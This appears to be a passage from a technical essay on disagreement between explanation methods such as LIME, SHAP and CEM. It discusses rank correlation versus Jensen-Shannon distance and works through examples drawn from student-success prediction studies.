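Some researchers nevertheless began to treat a higher correlation with established methods as proof that a new method was better. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) called this "agreement as evaluation" and tested what it would imply. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM and DistilBERT, using three trained copies of each model and 500 texts from each of five datasets.

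| Mean τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five other methods | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Between attention and those methods | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The averages among the five methods exclude pairs in which one method builds on the other, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. On the BiLSTM, attention appears to be the outlier, as it did to Jain and Wallace. But on DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with each other. Rejecting attention for its low correlations would therefore mean rejecting nearly all of these methods for DistilBERT. At most one of them could be close to the truth, and the correlations wouldn't show which one.

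Neely and colleagues (2022) add that a low τ can hide agreement that people would notice. In their heatmaps for a sentence from a film review, almost all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average τ for the sentence is 0.01. Correlations over long lists of unimportant features are known to have this weakness, so the example is a stronger argument against computing τ over all words than against comparing methods. Comparing only the top words would help, but they note that there is no systematic way to choose how many.

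Their deeper objection is that there may be no single correct ranking. If two sentences contradict each other because of one word in each, it is unclear which word should rank first. Several rankings could describe the model equally well, and methods that return different ones would then look worse than they are. Sarpong and Commey cite a related mathematical result that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that some disagreement is unavoidable.

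Neely and colleagues recommend testing the quality of explanations directly, and in 2022 they also suggested having people check whether explanations match their intuition. Intuition is a risky guide, because an explanation may look strange when the model is doing something it shouldn't. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses three direct tests of how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Infidelity compares the explanation's scores with the changes in output when the input changes. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops without the selected features, and sufficiency measures how much it drops with only those features. These tests can rank the same two explanations differently, so choosing a test involves deciding what a good explanation is.

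### Training a model so that methods agree

Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that their explanations are right, because researchers can train a model to increase it. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) trained models both to predict accurately and to produce a high correlation between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, these two methods ordered 87% of feature pairs identically after normal training and 96% after the new training. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, such as LIME and SHAP. On a dataset about electricity prices, the new training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

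Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the methods might agree only because their explanations had become meaningless. They had no correct explanations to compare with, so they added features made of random noise, which a good explanation should ignore. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one noise feature in its top five 11.8% of the time after normal training and 9.1% of the time after training for agreement. A random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time, so the explanations had clearly not become meaningless. But ignoring noise is a weak test, and passing it doesn't show that the methods rank the real features correctly.

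The new models were also closer to linear, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Many attribution methods agree on linear models, yet agreement hardly improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues made models more linear in another way.

Users of a model trained for agreement have less reason to worry about which attribution method they choose. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that agreement doesn't in itself make a model easier to interpret. It also isn't evidence about the explanations of the original model, because training for agreement replaces that model with another one. And once an analyst has trained a model to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

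### What disagreement still shows

*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign of robustness. This is reasonable if robustness means that the conclusion doesn't change with the method. Agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because methods can share a flaw. For example, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so both will tend to be wrong if Shapley values are the wrong quantity for the question.

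Disagreement is useful despite the objections to "agreement as evaluation". Neely and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't make any of the methods wrong, but means that nobody can assume they are interchangeable. If LIME ranks late viewing first for the failing student and SHAP ranks quizzes first, the teacher can't tell which method is right, but learns that either conclusion depends on the method.

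This argument works only if LIME and SHAP disagree more than reruns of the same method do. If two runs of SHAP also switch between quizzes and late viewing, the conclusion depends on the random seed as well as the method, and replacing LIME with SHAP won't help. The teacher would then do better to treat the two features as equally important, or to ask for a larger background sample before she speaks to the student.

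## When the two measures disagree

Rank correlation and the Jensen-Shannon distance can point in opposite directions for the same two attributions, even when the analyst has made no mistake. Two invented students show how extreme this can get:

| | Quizzes | Delay | Sessions | Regularity | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, method A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Clara, method B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.41 |
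| David, method A | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.24 | | |
| David, method B | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.26 | −1 | 0.027 |

For Clara, both methods rank the features in the same order but distribute the importance very differently. A teacher with time to discuss only one thing with her would choose quizzes under either method, so the Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.41 doesn't affect that choice. The distance matters when the teacher is deciding whether quizzes are enough, because the other features account for 60% of the importance under method A and only 15% under method B.

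The distance matters more if the teacher has ten hours of tutoring to divide. Splitting them in proportion to importance would give quizzes 4 hours under method A and 8.5 hours under method B, while regularity would get an hour under A and six minutes under B. In total, 4.5 of the ten hours would go to something different. (A proportional split is only a rule of thumb, since a feature's importance doesn't show how much an hour of help would achieve.)

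The two methods rank David's features in exactly opposite orders, but the disagreement matters little to his teacher. Only 18 minutes of the ten hours would go to something different. If she can act on only one feature, she would pick quizzes under method A and regularity under method B, but the wrong pick would make almost no difference, because method B gives quizzes 24% of the importance and regularity 26%.

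The reversed order does matter when people receive only the order. If a bank's letter names only the main reason for refusing a loan, an applicant with shares like David's would get a different reason from each method. It would be better to tell the applicant that there was no main reason, because four features mattered about equally.

### Why a small distance limits the swaps

David's case reflects a general rule. If the distance is small, two features can swap places only if their shares are close together.

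Suppose quizzes are ahead of delay in list *p* and behind it in list *q*. The two gaps between them add up to

(*p*(quizzes) − *p*(delay)) + (*q*(delay) − *q*(quizzes)) = (*p*(quizzes) − *q*(quizzes)) + (*q*(delay) − *p*(delay))

The right-hand side rearranges the same four numbers to give the change in each feature's share from one list to the other. Together, these two changes can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes over all features. That sum is twice the total variation distance *V*, the amount of importance that would have to move to turn one list into the other. The two gaps therefore add up to at most 2*V*.

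The other half of the argument uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With natural logarithms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two lists is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The midpoint is *V*/2 from each list, so each list's divergence from it is at least 2 × (*V*/2)² = *V*²/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, so it is also at least *V*²/2. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, and taking the square root gives

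*V* ≤ √(2 ln 2) × distance ≈ 1.18 × distance

combined gap ≤ 2*V* ≤ 2.36 × distance

For David, the limit is 0.063, and the largest combined gap among his features is 0.04, between quizzes and regularity. In other cases, the combined gap can almost reach the limit. If two features have all the importance, split 52% to 48% in one list and 48% to 52% in the other, the combined gap is 0.08 and the limit also rounds to 0.08.

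For features with small shares, a sharper version is more useful. If *w* is the share of importance that the two features have together, averaged over both lists, then

combined gap ≤ 2.36 × √*w* × distance

This follows from the fact that a feature with shares *a* and *b* adds at least (*a* − *b*)²/(4(*a* + *b*)) to the divergence in natural logarithms. The table gives both limits in percentage points:

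| Distance | Any two features | Two features with 10% between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.10 | 23.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.20 | 47.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.40 | 94.2 | 20 (no limit) |

The smaller of the two gaps is at most half the combined gap, so at a distance of 0.10, for example, no two features can swap places if both methods put them more than 12 points apart. The same limits hold for averages over students if we count the gap as zero for students whose two features don't swap.

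"Close" here means close in percentage points, not in ratio. Suppose one method gives one feature 2% of the importance and another 0.2%, and a second method swaps these two shares but agrees on everything else. The larger share is ten times the smaller, yet the distance is only 0.11. In a list of 420 features, where the average share is 0.24%, almost every pair is close in this sense. A small distance therefore constrains the order of the few large features but hardly that of the rest, so two methods can have a small distance and a ρ near zero.

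The Jensen-Shannon distance can be large even when the rank correlation is perfect. Two methods can order all features identically while one divides the importance almost evenly and the other gives nearly all of it to the top-ranked feature. ρ is then 1, but the distance approaches 0.74 with four features, 0.87 with ten and 0.99 with 420.

### Five courses, five methods and two heatmaps

The 2022 study of student success by Swamy and colleagues reported both measures for the same explanations, so it shows how often they part ways on real data. It covered five online courses that a Swiss university, EPFL, ran between 2013 and 2015:

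| Course | Weeks | Students | Passed | Scores per attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Signal Processing 1 | 10 | 5,629 | 26.8% | 420 |
| Digital Signal Processing 2 | 10 | 4,012 | 23.1% | 420 |
| Geomatics | 15 | 452 | 45.1% | 630 |
| African Cities | 13 | 5,643 | 9.9% | 546 |
| Microcontrollers | 13 | 4,069 | 5.1% | 546 |

The raw data covered 75,992 students, many of whom had watched a few videos and left. A simple model based on the first two weeks' grades could identify most of these, so the researchers removed everyone it gave more than a 99% probability of failing. They trained a BiLSTM neural network for each course on the remaining students' weekly activity. The network for the first signal-processing course had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for passing and failing students) of 93.9%.

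They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and CEM. They sorted the failing students by predicted probability and picked 50 at even intervals, then did the same for the passing students. The sample therefore includes confident predictions, uncertain ones and confident mistakes. But it doesn't represent the typical student. In the microcontroller course, passing students make up half of the sample but only 5% of the class.

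For each student and each pair of methods, Swamy and colleagues calculated ρ and the Jensen-Shannon distance over all weekly scores, then averaged each measure over the 100 students. They present the averages as one heatmap per measure and describe the patterns in words, without quoting averages for particular pairs. In their conference slides, both colour scales appear to run from 0 to 1. This is consistent with a base-2 distance, but a distance calculated with natural logarithms would also fit on that scale.

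The two heatmaps mostly agree. On both, LIME is far from every other method and the two SHAP methods are close together, which was the researchers' built-in check. Much of LIME's difference from the other methods could come from its feature limit. If the study used the default of ten features, as the group's next study did, LIME's ρ can be at most 0.26 in the ten-week courses, 0.23 in the 13-week courses and 0.22 in geomatics.

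The clearest conflict concerns CEM. On the microcontroller course, all methods except LIME, including CEM, had strong rank correlations with one another, but CEM was far from all of them by Jensen-Shannon distance. The conflict is milder on the second signal-processing course and on geomatics, where CEM and DiCE correlated equally well with the SHAP methods, but DiCE was closer to them by distance, as it was on every course.

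One explanation is that CEM's results repeat Clara's case on a larger scale. On the first signal-processing course, the SHAP methods and DiCE spread importance fairly evenly over their top features, while CEM's scores varied more. Suppose the same happened on the microcontroller course, and SHAP gave the 50 most important of the 546 scores 30% of the importance while CEM gave the same 50 scores 80%. If they otherwise agreed, ρ would be 1 and the distance 0.44. Converting CEM's output may have made its scores more uneven, because the conversion enlarges the scores of features that vary a lot.

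But zeros could produce the same pattern. If 300 of the 546 scores were zero under both methods, and the methods put the other 246 in unrelated orders, ρ would still average 0.89, because both methods would rank the same 300 features last. Features that are zero in both lists add nothing to the distance, so it would still be large. That many zeros is plausible for a course that 95% of students failed, because some activities may hardly have occurred in the later weeks.

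The two explanations have opposite consequences for a teacher. In the first, CEM and SHAP agree on which features matter most, and in the second they agree only on which features don't matter. Recalculating ρ without the features that score zero under both methods would show which explanation is right.

The distance heatmaps also looked more alike across courses than the correlation heatmaps did. Concentration probably explains this too, since it depends heavily on the method. LIME's feature limit alone can keep its distance from SHAP large on two courses, even if the two methods agree much better on one of them. ρ depends more on the order of hundreds of small scores and on the number of zeros, and both can easily change from course to course.

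### Does the method matter more than the course?

Swamy and colleagues concluded that the importance scores depend much more on the explanation method than on the course. They based this on both heatmaps and on a principal component analysis, which plots each list of scores as a point on a plane while preserving as much of the variation between lists as possible. The points clustered by method rather than by course.

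The heatmaps can't support this conclusion, because every cell compares two methods on the same course. Suppose the two methods give Clara's lists on one course and the same lists in reverse on another, so that quizzes go from most important to least important. On each course, the methods have a ρ of 1 and a distance of 0.41, so the heatmaps are identical. But changing the course reverses the order, with a distance between the courses of 0.39 under method A and 0.89 under method B. In this example the course matters more than the method, which the heatmaps don't show. Similar heatmaps show only that the same methods disagree on every course.

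The component analysis compares courses, so it is the better evidence, but it used scores scaled from 0 to 1, not importance shares. A method that gives many features a middling score and one that gives a few features a high score will be far apart on such a plot, even if they rank the features in the same order. The clusters may reflect each method's typical score sizes as much as its choice of features. It is also unclear how the analysis handled courses whose lists differ in length (420, 546 and 630 scores).

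To test directly whether the method or the course matters more, an analyst could first combine the weeks, so that every course has the same 42 features, and then produce one list per method and course. The 25 lists form 50 pairs that differ only in method and 50 that differ only in course. If the method matters more, the pairs that differ only in method should be further apart on average, which the analyst can check with both measures.

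The group's next study, *Trusting the Explainers* (2023), came close to this test. Swamy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP across nine courses, seven online and two flipped classrooms (where students watch the lectures before class), and also compared each method with itself on different courses. LIME and SHAP never agreed strongly. But within a method, only SHAP showed strong rank correlations, and only among four courses on programming and linear algebra. LIME did not correlate significantly with itself across courses.

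The researchers read these results as confirming their earlier claim, but the results only partly justify that reading. They found agreement only within a method, never between methods, which supports the claim. But if LIME's ranking on one course is unrelated to its ranking on the next, changing the course disrupts the order about as much as changing the method does. Some of this disruption could be noise, since each LIME explanation scores so few features that the averages for minor ones depend on a handful of students. The top-ten features give the claim more support, because each method's top ten tended to be similar across courses, although SHAP's still varied a lot.

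The answer also depends on which courses and methods a study includes. The methods in the 2022 study were deliberately chosen from different families, but its five courses came from one university, used the same 42 features and network design, and included two successive versions of one course. More varied courses or models might have made the choice of method look less important.

Other research suggests that disagreement between methods also varies with the model and the task. Silva (2024) applied nine explanation methods to models of student success and found a very strong correlation between a model's performance and how well the methods agreed when explaining it. This doesn't show that improving a model makes the methods agree, since an easier prediction task could produce both better performance and closer agreement. Mitra and Gilpin found that the average difference between SHAP and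 LIME changed significantly between regression and classification tasks.

On these courses, which methods disagreed and how much they concentrated importance seem to have depended mostly on the method. The evidence that the method also matters more for the order of the features is much weaker.

### Testing the methods against a curriculum

Since the measures can't show which method is right, the 2022 study also compared explanations with the structure of a course. The instructor of the first signal-processing course had mapped which skills build on which. Swamy and colleagues trained new models to predict whether a student would do better or worse than average on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9, and checked whether LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM assigned importance to activity in the prerequisite weeks.

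For week 5, all three methods gave noticeable importance to activity in week 4, one of its prerequisites. This is only weak evidence that they detected the prerequisite, because week 4 also comes just before week 5, and recent activity would probably matter anyway. Week 9 is a better test, since its prerequisites are weeks 5 and 6. LIME missed them, PermutationSHAP gave somewhat more importance to two features in week 6, and CEM gave medium importance to video time in both weeks. However, none of the features measured performance directly, so the models may not have used the prerequisites much.

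For this test, the researchers replaced the scores with points so that differences in the size of the scores would not bias the comparison. Each student's top feature got ten points, the second got nine, and so on down to one for the tenth.

### Why the next study dropped the distance

In the 2023 study, Swamy and colleagues stopped comparing scores between methods because LIME has a default limit of ten features. A distance between LIME and SHAP would largely have measured the effect of that limit. They kept Spearman's ρ to compare the order of the features.

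They added the Jaccard similarity of the top ten (1 minus the Jaccard distance), because a teacher can act on only a few features.

Dropping the distance was sensible for a study comparing one sparse method with one dense one, but it didn't remove the problem, because the limit also lowers ρ. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging each feature over the weeks and then over the students before ranking, which fills in many of LIME's zeros. The study therefore measures agreement about the class as a whole rather than individual students, so its correlations aren't comparable with those from 2022. It also can't show whether two methods that share a top feature give it 15% of the importance or 80%.

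The two remaining measures also disagreed. The researchers describe the two patterns as "very different" and conclude that the choice of measure is essential. For example, the two African Cities courses, one in English and one in French, had very similar top-ten features under both methods, but ρ did not reflect this similarity. This is not so surprising, because with the study's 110 features, two lists that agree only on the order of the top ten have an average ρ of 0.25.

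Neither measure accounts for the sign of an attribution. In one comparison, LIME gave positive importance to starting quizzes early, while SHAP gave it negative importance. Both methods scored the feature as important, so the absolute scores hid a contradiction that would matter to a teacher planning to encourage early starts.

In the study, 21 university teachers also said which explanations they trusted. Each saw explanations for two courses from LIME, SHAP and a deliberately misleading method, without knowing which was which. For one flipped programming course, 80% chose SHAP, but for the online course on the same subject, 40% chose the misleading method, 30% chose LIME and 30% chose SHAP. Only three teachers chose the same method for both of their courses. A teacher's preference is therefore a poor way to settle a disagreement between methods.

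Even so, 18 of the 21 could think of at least one improvement to the course, most often moving quiz problems to other weeks or reordering the material. This shows that people can act on explanations despite disagreement, but not that their changes would help students.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When ρ and the Jensen-Shannon distance conflict, it is best to rule out technical causes first, then look at the features that swapped places, and finally check the top-ranked features. The technical check comes first because a scaling or tie error can make the later steps meaningless.

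Rescaling a whole list can change the distance but not ρ, so a high ρ with a large distance is a reason to check that both lists contain importance shares and not min-max scores. Ties affect ρ but not the distance, so the analyst should confirm that tied features get average ranks, then recalculate ρ without the features that are zero in both lists. A ρ near 1 with a distance of exactly 1 is always an error caused by how the software ordered the zeros.

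To measure concentration, the analyst can sort each list from the largest share to the smallest, ignoring which feature each share belongs to, and calculate the divergence between the sorted lists. No other way of matching the shares gives a lower value, so this part of the divergence would remain even if the methods ranked the features in the same order. The rest comes from differences in order. For Clara, sorting leaves the divergence unchanged, so all of it is due to concentration. David's sorted lists are identical, which means the divergence between the original lists comes entirely from differences in order.

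When two methods rank a pair of features in opposite orders, the analyst finds the gap between the two features' scores under each method and takes the smaller gap. If it is tiny, at least one method scores the features as nearly equal, and the swap is not a real contradiction. A good threshold is how much the scores differ between two runs of the same method. For long lists, software can sort the swapped pairs by their smaller gap, largest first, so that a person needs to read only the first few.

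Suppose one method gives five features shares of 0.50, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11, and another gives them 0.52, 0.10, 0.12, 0.125 and 0.135. The rank correlation ρ is 0, as if the orders were unrelated, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is only 0.06. Six pairs of features have swapped order, and the two features in each pair are within 3 points of each other under at least one method. If reruns move shares by about 3 points, the low ρ has no practical meaning.

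In that example, both methods also rank the same feature first, more than 35 points ahead of the next. A teacher who can act on only one feature can therefore ignore the ρ of 0. If she can act on three, the analyst should compare the two methods' top-three lists, which share only one feature here, and tell her that the second and third places are nearly arbitrary.

A harder case needs all the steps:

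| | Quizzes | Delay | Sessions | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

ρ is 0.8 and the distance is 0.24. Both lists are shares, and neither has ties. The sorted lists have a divergence of 0.0508 bits, compared with 0.0575 for the original lists, so 88% of the divergence is due to concentration. Only quizzes and delay have swapped places. Method A puts them 2 points apart and method B 35 points apart, so only method B clearly prefers one to the other. The top features differ, but a teacher can still make a choice that suits both methods. Starting with quizzes would mean passing over a feature that method B gives 35 more points, while starting with delay gives up only 2 points under method A. She should start with delay.
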